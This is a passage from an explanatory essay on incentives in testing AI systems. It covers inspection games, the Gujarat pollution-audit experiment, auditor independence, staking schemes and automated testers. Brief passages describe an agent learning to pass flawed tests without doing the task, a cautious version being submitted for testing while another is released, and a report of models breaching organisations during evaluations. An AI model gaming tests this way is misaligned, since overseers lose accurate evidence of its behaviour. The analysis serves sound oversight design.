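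When total effort counts, one more test on top of the tester's 800 would save the developer only 0.56 and cost it 1, so the developer runs none. Varian shows that the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work. (Both parties did some work in the example with e²/2 because the first bit of effort cost almost nothing.) The testing may therefore fall to the party with the higher cost per test. If the developer could run tests at three quarters of the tester's cost, the efficient outcome would be for the developer to run 1,155 tests and the tester none. But the developer would run only 693 by itself, fewer than the tester's 800, so it still leaves all the testing to the tester.

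The shortfall grows with the number of companies that rely on the same tests. If ten companies each have as much to lose as this tester, they still run only 800 tests between them, because each is satisfied with that total. The efficient number is now 2,600. The total cost of testing and harm is 9,250, compared with 5,200 at the efficient number.

The best-shot case has an equilibrium here that the total-effort case lacks, although Varian treats the two as equivalent. Only the longer run counts, so if the developer runs 600 tests, a tester who wants 800 must run all 800 itself rather than add 200. That would bring its total cost to 1,600, including its share of the harm, compared with 1,067 if it ran none. The party with less at stake can therefore end up doing all the testing, with fewer tests than the other party would have run.

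### Low effort that nobody wants

In the weakest-link case, neither party can free-ride. Suppose the developer tests the model while the tester checks the tools and permissions the company gives the model. If a serious fault in either part can delete the database, thorough testing of one is little use without thorough testing of the other, although counting only the lower number exaggerates this. Each party is willing to match the other up to the number it would choose alone, so any equal number up to 600 is an equilibrium. If they bore equal shares of the harm, the best equilibrium would be the efficient 707 each. Varian proves that the best equilibrium is efficient for any number of identical parties.

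The parties may still settle on a much worse equilibrium. The minimum-effort game is a simple model of this. Suppose each party tests its own part for either one week or four. Each week of testing lowers a party's own payoff by 1, and each party gains 2 for every week completed by whoever tests less.

| | Tester: 1 week | Tester: 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer: 1 week** | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| **Developer: 4 weeks** | −2, 1 | 4, 4 |

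There are two Nash equilibria, one where both do one week and one where both do four. Everyone prefers four, but a developer who expects the tester to stop after one week would waste three weeks by continuing. If the developer thinks the tester will do four weeks with probability q, the developer's expected payoff is 4q − 2(1 − q) from four weeks and 1 from one week. Four weeks is the better choice only if q is more than one half.

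Confidence that everyone else will test thoroughly is harder to sustain in a larger group. Suppose a system has ten parts, each tested by a different party, and each party is 90% likely to do four weeks of testing. The chance that the other nine all do so is only 39%. Each party then does best to stop after one week, even though it thinks each of the others will probably do all four.

Larger rewards may not be necessary, since the parties already want the better outcome. They need to know what the others will do, and Varian finds that taking turns is enough. A developer who does four weeks of work first, and lets the tester see the results, can expect the tester to do four weeks as well.

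The law can also set expectations, but whether this helps depends on the liability rule. If the developer had to compensate the tester for every loss, the tester would have no reason to test its own part, and the developer's tests would be wasted. Varian shows that a fault-based rule avoids this. In the example with 707 tests each, a court could treat that number as due care and make a party that ran fewer pay for the other's losses. Both running 707 would then be an equilibrium, and each would know from the standard what to expect of the other. Full compensation works better when total effort counts and the developer's tests cost no more than the tester's. The developer then runs all 1,000 tests, and the tester doesn't need to run any.

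### Leaving the work to whoever comes next

Taking turns is less helpful when total effort counts, because the party that goes first may leave all the testing to the other. Suppose the shares are reversed, so that the developer bears 64% of the harm. If both chose at the same time, the developer would run 800 tests. But a developer who goes first can release the agent untested, knowing that the tester will then run 600. The developer's total cost is then 1,067 instead of 1,600. Varian concludes that the party with the lower ratio of benefit to cost should go first if the aim is the highest reliability. Software usually goes from developer to tester, which is risky when the developer has more to lose.

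Regulation can give the first party the same opportunity. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. Both can spend money to make it safer, and they share the revenue. Suppose the final product earns 2 per unit of safety, they split this revenue equally, and each pays the square of the amount of safety it adds. Each then adds 0.5, for a total of 1.

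Suppose a regulator requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.9. The developer can add nothing and rely on the specialist to comply. The developer's profit rises from 0.75 to 0.9, while the specialist's falls from 0.75 to 0.09, which is still better than abandoning the product. The final safety level falls from 1 to 0.9. If the regulator also requires the developer to add at least 0.5, the level returns to 1. The example holds the revenue split fixed, but Laufer and colleagues find that weak rules for specialists alone can reduce safety in a wide range of settings, including some where the two bargain over the split in advance.

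A newer model, presented in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), is more reassuring. In it, one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms that build products on it. The firms bear the cost of accidents, and both they and the provider can pay for safety training data. Each firm has a target for the total amount of data and buys whatever the provider hasn't already supplied. If a firm wants the equivalent of 10,000 examples for its own product, and the provider's more general data is worth 1,000 of them, the firm collects 9,000. If the provider doubles its contribution, the firm collects 8,000. The total stays at the firm's target until the provider's data alone is enough to meet it, and any further contribution from the provider raises the total.

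A minimum safety standard for the firms doesn't reduce the provider's investment in this model either. Tsoy attributes the different result to Laufer and colleagues' simpler cost function and the lack of competition between specialists in their model. But the provider may still invest too little, because each firm negotiates its own fee and the provider receives only part of what its safety work is worth to them all. The model also assumes perfect enforcement and excludes catastrophic failures, so its results have little bearing on the cases in which too little investment would do the most harm.

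### Do two people check better than one?

Social loafing is the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* reports two experiments in which people had to cross-check an automated system while doing other tasks. Some worked alone and others shared the checking with a partner. The researchers told some pairs that only the team's performance would count, and told the rest to expect individual feedback.

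People in pairs without individual feedback found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and a pair's combined results were no better than one person's. With individual feedback, people in pairs worked about as hard as people working alone, and pairs did better than individuals. Another experiment on routine error-checking, *redundant systems influences on performance*, found that adding a second checker can either strengthen or blur people's sense of accountability, and that people who feel accountable check more accurately and spend longer checking.

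In the model at the start of this section, the counterpart of individual feedback is an additional penalty on each party for every fault it misses, whether or not the other finds it. With a penalty of 0.22, both choose the efficient e of 0.44. To apply this penalty, someone would have to keep separate records of what each party found. Even then, a fault that both missed would show up only after release.

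At software companies, a colleague usually reviews a programmer's change before it becomes part of a product. At Meta, some programmers ask a whole team for a review instead of a particular person, which may lead each member to assume that someone else will do it. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) describes an experiment with 12,500 programmers. For half of them, software added one named reviewer to their team requests, chosen at random from its three best candidates. Naming someone reduced the time that changes spent in review by 11.6%, with no significant change in the time reviewers spent looking at each one. Because the experiment assigned programmers to the two groups at random, this is good evidence that naming a person speeds up reviews. The experiment didn't measure whether reviewers found more faults.

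Results on quality from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, point the other way. In *Group versus Individual Review Requests*, Kucera, Feitosa and colleagues (2026) analysed 66,318 changes to Firefox. About a quarter of the changes later turned out to have broken something that used to work. The odds of this were 30% lower when the programmer had asked only a group for review than when they had asked only named individuals. For a change with a 25% risk under individual review, that would mean about 19% under group review. Reviews took about the same time in both cases.

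Changes in both categories received an average of 1.16 completed reviews, so this result doesn't show that several checkers are better than one. When a group was asked to review a change, usually one member volunteered. Kucera and colleagues suggest that volunteers may be better suited to a change than the reviewer its author would have picked, although differences between teams could also explain the result. They found no link between the number of reviewers and later faults after adjusting for the size of the change and other factors. But programmers may ask for more reviewers when a change looks risky, which could hide a benefit from the extra checks.

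## What changes when the developer chooses, pays or informs the tester?

In Feijs's game, the developer and the tester compete for the same reward, and good work takes them the same effort. Real developers and testers are rarely in such equal positions. A release may be worth millions to the developer, while the tester earns a modest fee, often from the developer. The developer may also decide what the tester can examine, for how long, and who can read the report.

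### Unequal rewards and costs

Suppose the developer earns R₁ for a PASS and pays an extra c₁ for quality work, while the tester earns R₂ for a FAIL and pays an extra c₂. With the same verdicts as before, quality work raises a player's chance of winning by one half whatever the other does, either from 50% to 100% or from zero to 50%. It is worthwhile for the developer if

R₁ > 2c₁

and for the tester if

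R₂ > 2c₂.

Neither condition depends on what the other side earns. Suppose a release is worth $1 million to the developer, and quality work costs it an extra $200,000. The tester gets a $50,000 bonus for a FAIL, and careful testing costs it $100,000. The developer does quality work, because $1 million is more than $400,000. The tester does poor work, because the bonus would have to be more than $200,000, and it would still do poor work if the release were worth $10 million. Every system then passes with a subtle fault that nobody has looked for.

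The form of the tester's pay can matter more than the amount. The table shows a tester's average payoff under three contracts when careful testing costs 1.

| Tester's pay | Developer poor, tester poor | Developer poor, tester quality | Developer quality, tester poor | Developer quality, tester quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 for each FAIL | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Flat fee of 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Flat fee of 2, and another contract worth 2 after a PASS | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

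Whatever the developer does, careful testing raises the tester's payoff by 1 if the tester is paid per fault found, lowers it by 1 if the tester is paid a flat fee, and lowers it by 2 if the tester would lose the next contract after a FAIL. Poor testing is therefore the tester's dominant choice under the last two contracts. Raising the flat fee doesn't help, because the tester receives it whether or not it tests carefully.

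The developer may still do quality work when the tester does poor work, because even a few simple tests find an obvious fault half the time. But a tester who needs the next contract does best to run no tests and report a PASS, so the verdict no longer depends on the system's quality. If a PASS is worth 4 to the developer, the developer gets 4 from poor work and 3 from quality work. It therefore does poor work, and users get a certified system with an obvious fault.

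Many testers on flat fees still work carefully, out of professional pride or to protect their reputation. An employer can strengthen these motives with back-checks, in which a second tester repeats some of the work. Suppose back-checks cover a share b of the systems and always find the fault, and the tester loses X if a back-check shows that it missed one. Careful testing makes a miss less likely by one half, so it saves the tester bX/2 on average. With back-checks of 20%, a tester on a flat fee will work carefully if X is more than 10. If the tester would also lose a contract worth 2 after a FAIL, X has to be more than 20. The employer can therefore halve the penalty it needs by not letting the developer award the next contract.

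### Access, time, publication and choice

A developer can also weaken testing without changing the tester's fee. The table shows how the equilibrium of the earlier inspection game changes if the developer has some control over the tester. It assumes that the tester's reward of 25 comes from publishing what it finds, and that the developer repairs every fault the tester reports.

| Developer's control | Effect | Careless versions | Versions released with a fault |
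|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 25% | 20% |
| Lets the tester examine half the system | Detection probability falls from 0.8 to 0.4 | 50% | 40% |
| Blocks half the publications | Average reward falls from 25 to 12.5 | 50% | 40% |
| Withholds a contract worth 10 after a reported fault | Reward falls from 25 to 15 | 42% | 33% |
| All of these | Detection 0.4, average reward 2.5 | 100% | 100% |

When the developer chooses, pays and informs the tester, a check earns the tester at most 1 on average and costs 5, so the tester never checks and the developer is always careless. The developer can prevent testing by making it unprofitable, without forbidding it.

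The table's figures for access assume the fault is equally likely to be in either half. But a developer usually knows more than the tester about where its system is weak. If the developer neglects package installation and lets the tester examine only file editing, the detection probability is zero, and no bonus will persuade the tester to search harder. Access also includes the kind of system the tester gets. A tester who can only type requests into a finished coding agent, with its safety filters switched on, can't tell whether the underlying model is safe or the filters are blocking its unsafe outputs.

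Time also affects detection, and testers may spend some of it learning how the system works. If that takes a week, a four-week visit leaves three weeks for searching and a two-week visit leaves only one, so halving the visit cuts the search time by two thirds.

A developer who controls publication can pick the most flattering result. Suppose a system has a fault that each tester finds with probability 0.8. If the developer commissions one report, there is a 20% chance that it misses the fault. If the developer commissions five independent reports, there is a 67% chance that at least one misses it, and the developer can publish that one and withhold the others. A reader who doesn't know about the other four will give it far too much weight.

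Choosing the tester can do as much damage, even without a corrupt agreement. Suppose half of all versions have a fault, a strict tester finds 80% of faults and a lenient one finds 20%. The strict tester fails 40% of versions and the lenient one fails 10%. If the developer changes testers after every FAIL and keeps the same one after every PASS, each test by the strict tester is four times as likely to lead to a change. The lenient tester will eventually examine 80% of versions. Together, the two testers will find 32% of faults, compared with 50% if a coin toss decided who examined each version. The developer may sincerely think it is replacing testers who are hard to work with. The strict tester loses business and can win it back by becoming lenient.

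### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these problems comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and whether anyone checked their work.

A 1996 court order requires Gujarat's more polluting plants to have an annual audit. Auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and air emissions, and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant used to hire and pay its own auditor. The rules were strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. A plant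 that filed no report could lose its water and electricity.

Audits often sold for less than a proper one cost to carry out, which suggests that many auditors weren't doing the work. A proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), and plants that kept the old system later reported paying about 24,000 on average.

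The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For a random half of them, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
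- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made back-checks at some of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that this might happen. Auditors reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for fine particles in boiler smoke, but back-checks found 59% of them above it. Only 19% of the back-check readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the auditors put 73% of plants in that range, presumably because a plant that barely complies attracts less suspicion than one that has very low readings.

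Across all pollutants, 56% of back-check readings at these plants were within the limits, but auditors overstated that share by 29 percentage points. The reforms reduced the overstatement by 23 points, or about 80%, but did not end false reporting. Under the new system, auditors still reported particle readings just below the limit at 39% of plants, while back-checks found such readings at 14%.

The same audit firms reported more honestly when the plant was no longer their customer, so better auditors moving to the better-paid work doesn't explain the result. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two systems and found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new one.

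About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed group also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and almost all of it was at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. This pattern fits the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit. In the inspection game, too, better detection deters carelessness only if the penalty is large enough.

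The estimated fall in pollution is less certain than the estimated change in reporting. It depends partly on a few plants in the comparison group with extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings nearly halves the estimate. The researchers argue that the readings are genuine because those plants had a record of violations.

### Which change made the difference?

The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't separate their effects, but two non-randomised comparisons offer some clues. When accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. Auditors who had recently faced a back-check also became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those reports too.

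The sums suggest that the money from each audit does not fully explain why some auditors reported honestly. Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking the measurements properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than not taking them. An auditor who invented the readings would have lost at most 17,500 rupees in accuracy pay, the difference between the highest and lowest rates. On these averages, inventing readings was still more profitable in the short run. Honest auditors probably also feared losing future work or their certificates, although some may have had lower costs than average.

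A higher fee alone would probably have changed little, since an auditor could take it and still report whatever the plant wanted. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires by Di Tella and Schargrodsky, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. With random assignment but no back-checks, a plant could still have bribed whichever auditor it got.

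The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought a benefit of $7,300. The regulator issued guidelines in 2015 that require random assignment, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, a research network to which the four economists belong. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, published by 3ie, which helped fund the study, reports that the regulator also adopted a predetermined fee. The regulator's decision shows that the reform was practical, but its effects were measured over only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the back-checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

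### From pollution to learned systems

Much the same conflict of interest should arise with learned systems, because a tester who depends on the developer for its next contract has the same reason to be lenient as an auditor who depends on a factory. Duflo and colleagues cite similar evidence from finance, a study by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

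The remedy is harder to transfer to learned systems, because back-checks need something that two people can measure in the same way. In Gujarat, the auditors and the colleges used the same equipment and procedures to measure the same pollutants at the same outlets. An auditor of a learned system has no equivalent quantity to measure, and can't inspect the mechanism instead. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) explains that a model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training, so nobody can judge whether it is safe by reading its code.

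Some tests of learned systems produce results that can be compared. If a tester reports 3 failures in 1,000 standard tasks and a second tester, back-checking the work, finds 30 in another 1,000 of the same kind, something is wrong with the first report. Open-ended searches for unknown faults are harder to compare, because a careful tester can easily miss what another finds. Suppose a quarter of versions have a fault and a careful search finds it half the time. In 20 back-checks, a careful second tester would find an average of 1.25 missed faults if the first tester had searched carefully, and 2.5 if the first had not searched at all. With numbers this small, luck could easily make a careful tester look worse than one who did no searching. Planted faults are a better check on this kind of work, since the employer knows they are there.

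Random assignment needs a pool of qualified testers. The regulator in Gujarat could draw on several dozen audit firms. If only two or three organisations can test the most capable AI models, a developer has fewer lenient testers to choose from, but random assignment is also less likely to separate a developer from a tester it has grown too close to. Testers also need time to learn a complicated system, and for such cases Duflo and colleagues suggest keeping the same assigned auditor for more than a year.

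The Gujarat scheme had two other weaknesses that would be serious for AI. The plants knew the audit dates in advance, so they could run their filters properly on the day. A developer could likewise submit a cautious version of its agent for testing and release a different one. Also, about 30% of the plants filed no report each year, and some of them may have avoided filing because they polluted too much. A voluntary testing scheme would also miss some developers, probably including those whose systems would do worst.

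### Embedded evaluators and audit laws

Developers of the most capable AI models have begun to promise outsiders more access. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should have embedded evaluators from other organisations. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to doing so, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

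An embedded evaluator could watch a model develop instead of receiving a finished one shortly before release. That should help with access and time, the two kinds of control that affect detection, but it does not by itself change the evaluator's reward. An evaluator that the company chooses, pays and can dismiss still has something to lose by reporting a fault. In the inspection game, the tester stops checking altogether once reporting a fault would lose it future work worth 18.75 or more. Judging the pledges therefore requires knowing who can dismiss the evaluators and who decides what they publish, as well as what they can see.

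Working inside a company may also make it harder to stay impartial. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to be impartial. The Gujarat results are more encouraging, since the same audit firms became more honest when their incentives changed. But those auditors spent about three days a year at each plant, while an embedded evaluator might work with the same people every day.

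Illinois SB 315 requires audits from 2028, and California's approach includes a registry of auditors. Before the experiment, Gujarat both required audits and certified auditors, yet the auditors still produced false reports on a large scale. A registry makes it easier for a regulator to assign auditors by lottery or remove those whose work fails a back-check. But if developers choose an auditor from the list and negotiate the fee, the registry may exclude incompetent auditors while leaving competent ones with the same reason to be lenient.

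Even an independent evaluator can make mistakes. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. If an outside evaluator helped set up a misconfigured test, the incident is evidence of error but only weak evidence of low effort. Suppose a careful evaluator misconfigures one test in 100 and a careless one misconfigures four. Over 100 tests, the careful evaluator has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake and the careless one has a 98% chance. Learning that a mistake happened should so raise the odds that the evaluator was careless by only about half. The number of tests and the precautions taken would be much better evidence of the evaluator's effort.

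### Letting a third party set the rewards

If the developer shouldn't set the tester's rewards, someone else has to. In a regulatory market, the government licenses private regulators and AI companies must buy oversight from one of them. The regulators compete, which should encourage them to find better ways to test. But if companies choose their own regulator, they can shop for a lenient one, so the government has to penalize leniency. Bova and co-authors have modelled how to keep such regulators vigilant.

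The inspection game gives a rough estimate of how large the tester's penalty must be. Suppose the government pays the tester a flat fee, arranges back-checks of 20% of versions, and fines the tester X if a back-check finds a fault it missed. Missing a fault then loses the tester 0.2X on average, which gives it the same incentive as a reward of that size for finding the fault. If X is 125, the developer is careless 25% of the time, as it is with a reward of 25. Raising X to 500 reduces carelessness to about 6%, whereas raising the developer's own penalty did not reduce it.

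This works only up to a point, because a tester can't lose more than it has, including the value of its licence. If that comes to 200, the government can't get the rate of carelessness below about 16% in this example. If each reported fault also costs the tester 10 in future business, as it may when companies choose their regulator, the lowest achievable rate is about 21%. Small specialist testers are the hardest to discipline this way, although they may be very good at finding faults.

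Agarwal and colleagues also have a third party, the principal, set the rewards for both the model that answers questions and the model that audits the answers. The principal wants good answers with few audits. No fixed set of rewards makes that combination an equilibrium if the answering model gains anything from a bad answer, because without audits nothing deters bad answers. The principal therefore tries one set for a while, measures the results on a sample, and uses them to choose the next set.

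Besides the reduction described earlier, they report 32% fewer hallucinations on a separate programming benchmark than with a simple fixed reward. This is encouraging for training pairs of AI models, which can go through thousands of rounds, but companies can't plan around rules that change every week. The principal also needs a sample of cases in which it can tell good answers from bad ones, and telling them apart is easier for programming problems than for most of what people ask of a learned system.

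Staking schemes make testers put up their own money. Shen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills*, propose one called SIGIL for skills, which are packages of instructions and tools that a coding agent can download and use. A committee of auditors votes on each skill, with more weight given to auditors with better reputations. Auditors can lose some of their stake by voting against the consensus or for a decision that is later overturned. Because a developer could change a skill after the audit, a loader checks that it matches the version the committee approved before an agent uses it.

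In tests on 1,079 real skills, the committee was right 97.6% of the time and wrongly cleared 1.5% of harmful skills. Its accuracy was stable when 20% to 40% of the auditors colluded. Shen and colleagues also report that honest auditing is the only Nash equilibrium in their model and the best long-run strategy in a simulation of 600 rounds. But their security model assumes that auditors holding most of the reputation are always honest, so the scheme protects against a corrupt minority but not against auditors in general becoming more lenient.

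Penalties for disagreeing with the consensus can also discourage an auditor from reporting a fault that others are likely to miss. Suppose, for simplicity, that five auditors have equal votes, and each has a 20% chance of finding a certain subtle fault and votes to reject the skill if it does. When one auditor finds the fault, the chance that at least two of the other four also find it is only 18%, so a vote to reject will be in the minority 82% of the time. If every losing vote carries the same penalty, and the scheme refunds auditors who turn out to be right, an honest vote is the better choice only if there is at least a 44% chance that the fault will come to light later. Rare failures of learned systems may not come to light for years.

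The evidence for reputation schemes is even weaker. *TrustChain-Review* (Naserameri, 2026) models a developer, a code reviewer and a platform that keeps tamper-resistant records of their work and adjusts their reputations. It simulates six arrangements, with 30 runs of each. Keeping full evidence on every change detected superficial reviews best but cost the most, while keeping it only for risky changes cost less and detected fewer. The simulation used data on real code changes and review comments, but not on test results or on faults that appeared later. It also assumed how developers and reviewers respond to incentives. As Naserameri acknowledges, tamper-resistant records can't guarantee honesty, since an approval can be recorded accurately even if the reviewer barely looked at the change.

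## What happens to effort when the tester is automated?

Boredom and the fear of losing the next contract don't affect automated testers, which are software that generates tests or judges their results. Some are simple scripts that run a thousand tests overnight, but many are learned systems themselves, such as language models that review other models' code. People still decide what the software tests and what to do about its findings, and the developer can study how it works. Automation therefore reduces the effort each check takes, but it can also make the checks easier to predict and the people who rely on them less attentive.

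### Cheaper checks

In the inspection game, the developer is careless with probability k/(dB), which is 25% when a check costs k = 5, finds a fault with probability d = 0.8 and then earns the tester B = 25. If automation cuts k to 1, the rate of carelessness becomes

1/(0.8 × 25) = 5%.

The tester still checks 25% of versions, since that rate doesn't depend on k. The share of versions that reach users with a fault falls from 20% to 4%, and the cost of checking falls from 1.25 to 0.25 per version.

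An automated check may also find fewer faults than a person would. A tool with k = 1 and d = 0.4 still reduces carelessness to 10%, because it costs less per fault found. But if d is below 0.2, the tool doesn't deter carelessness. A careless developer saves 10 and loses 50 only if the check finds the fault, so the expected loss is less than the saving. If an employer replaces the tester with a tool that costs almost nothing and finds 15% of faults, the developer is always careless, and 85% of versions reach users with a fault even if the tool checks every one.

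Automation also makes it easier to keep a promise to check, because a script runs on every version once someone has set it up. Suppose a scripted check costs 1 and a person's check costs 5. Scripting a check of every version then costs 1 per version, while paying a person to check 26% of versions costs an average of 1.3. Either level of checking is enough to keep the developer careful, but the script does so only if the developer can't switch it off.

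A developer that pays for only a small share of the harm still runs too few tests when tests become cheaper. In the earlier example, a developer that paid for 4% of the harm ran 200 tests when 1,000 would have been efficient. If the cost per test falls by 99%, the developer runs 2,000 tests, which is still only a fifth of the efficient number, now 10,000. The shortfall does much less damage, though. In units of the old cost per test, the total cost of testing and harm falls from 5,200 to 520, while the efficient total falls from 2,000 to 200.

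### Tests the developer can learn

These calculations assume that the developer can't tell which faults the tool will find. In Feijs's game, a poor test covers only one part of the coding agent, either file editing or package installation. If the developer can't predict which part the test will cover, it earns 2 on average for poor work and 3 for quality work.

But if the tester is a fixed script that tests only packages, a developer who knows this can neglect files and earn 4, while quality work still earns 3. The script doesn't have to be completely predictable. If the developer guesses the tested part correctly with probability g, poor work earns 4g on average, which is more than 3 when g is above 75%.

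Developers can exploit even a thorough fixed script, although they gain less by it. If the script runs simple tests on both files and packages and also tests files in depth, a developer who does poor work always fails, so quality work is still worth doing. But a subtle fault in packages now gets through every time, instead of half the time.

If a developer trains a coding agent to pass an automated test, training reinforces whatever passes, including behaviour that passes only because the test is flawed. The agent may learn to satisfy the test without learning to do the task, even if nobody intends it.

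Hidden tests slow this process down. Suppose a tool has 1,000 secret prompts and uses a random 100 of them in each check. The developer sees those 100 in the report and trains the system to handle them without removing the underlying fault. After seven checks, the developer knows about half of the prompts. That halves d, the chance that a check finds the fault, and carelessness doubles from 5% to about 10%. After 14 checks, the developer knows 77% of the prompts, d is below 0.2, and the tool no longer deters carelessness.

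The tester can prevent this by replacing the prompts after each check. If that adds 1 to the cost of a check, k is 2 and carelessness stays at 10%. Replacing the prompts every time is worse than reusing them for about the first seven checks, but better after that. A language model can write replacements cheaply, though one trained on the same data as the system under test may miss the same situations. The tester can instead report only the overall score, which reveals less to a developer who wants to cheat but also gives an honest one less help with repairs.

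### Why people relax

An alarm achieves nothing until someone investigates it, so the inspection game starts again with the person who reads the alarms. Suppose a free tool checks every version and raises an alarm for 80% of those with a fault and 10% of those without one. Investigating an alarm costs 5 in effort and always gives the right answer, and the person earns 25 if the fault is real. Investigation is therefore worthwhile only if at least 20% of alarms are real. If the developer is careless with probability s, the person is indifferent when

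0.8s/[0.8s + 0.1(1 − s)] = 0.2, which gives s ≈ 3%.

In equilibrium, the person investigates 25% of alarms, the rate at which the developer is indifferent between being careful and being careless (0.25 × 0.8 × 50 = 10). Even so, the developer is careless only 3% of the time, compared with 25% without the tool. But if the tool raises an alarm for 30% of sound versions, carelessness rises to about 9%. Once tests take almost no effort to run, the main burden of checking is the time people spend on false alarms.

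People may also relax because the tool is good. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, models a recruiter who gets a computer's score for each candidate, but the same reasoning applies to someone who decides whether to release software. Suppose half of all versions are sound, and the tool gives each version a score s between 0 and 1. The scores of sound versions have density as^(a−1), and those of faulty versions have density a(1 − s)^(a−1). When a is 1, the score carries no information, and a higher a means a more accurate tool. The probability that a version with score s is sound is

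s^(a−1)/[s^(a−1) + (1 − s)^(a−1)].

The reviewer gets 1 for a correct decision and can make certain of it by examining the version, at a cost of C. That is worth doing only when the probability is between C and 1 − C. A more accurate tool pushes the probability towards 0 or 1, so the reviewer examines fewer versions and follows the score on the rest. With C = 0.1, the results are:

| Accuracy of the tool alone | Versions the reviewer examines | Wrong decisions |
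|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 75% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 85% | 49% | 1.6% |
| 95% | 16% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 3% | 0.2% |

Improving the tool from 75% to 85% increases the number of wrong decisions, because the reviewer examines far fewer versions. Only a much better tool makes up for the lost effort. The table overstates the accuracy of decisions made with the useless tool, because real reviewers make mistakes. Dell'Acqua notes that with imperfect reviewers, accuracy would still fall at first as the tool improved but would end up higher than it started.

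More wrong decisions don't necessarily mean the reviewer is putting in too little effort. Going from 75% to 85% saves the reviewer about 0.031 per version in effort and adds about 0.006 wrong decisions. The reduced effort is justified unless the total harm from a wrong decision is more than about five times the harm to the reviewer. It probably is for many learned systems. If a reviewer approves a dangerous coding agent, for example, a customer may lose a database, which is much worse than the bonus the reviewer may lose.

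Athey, Bryan and Gans theorised in 2020 that AI quality and human effort may be substitutes. Dell'Acqua, who credits them, tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and had a financial incentive to choose well. The job required mathematics, and the applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical skills, so he knew the right answers. He randomly gave recruiters a perfect AI, a good one, a weaker one or none, and told them which kind they had.

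Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each application than those with the weaker one. They were also more likely to follow the AI's recommendations automatically, and their decisions were less accurate. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect. They improved on the weaker AI's advice but did worse than inexperienced colleagues with the better AI.

The accuracy results are less impressive than they sound. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the paper's results that recruiters were right 74.4% of the time with the good AI, 75.4% with the weaker one and 72.3% with none. The good AI was right 85% of the time on its own. Recruiters would have done much better if they had always followed it, so their lower accuracy must have come from overruling it when it was right. Collins concludes that they deferred to it too little.

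He also points out that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in several words as well as in the stated accuracy, so we can't tell which difference the recruiters were reacting to. He doubts that the difference in the recruiters' accuracy would replicate, but is more confident that the differences in time and effort would. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that people work less when they think a tool is good, but weak evidence that this makes the joint decisions of person and tool worse.

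Collins recommends removing people from simple prediction tasks like this one. That makes sense when someone has measured the tool's accuracy, as in the experiment. A developer can measure how often an automated tester finds common faults, but usually has too few examples of rare, serious ones to know whether the tool would do better without a person.

### Evidence from code review

Code review is a good place to look for these effects because many companies now have a language model review each pull request, a programmer's proposed change to the code. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer, and the company reached it about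 ten months later. Over the study period, reviews changed as follows.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

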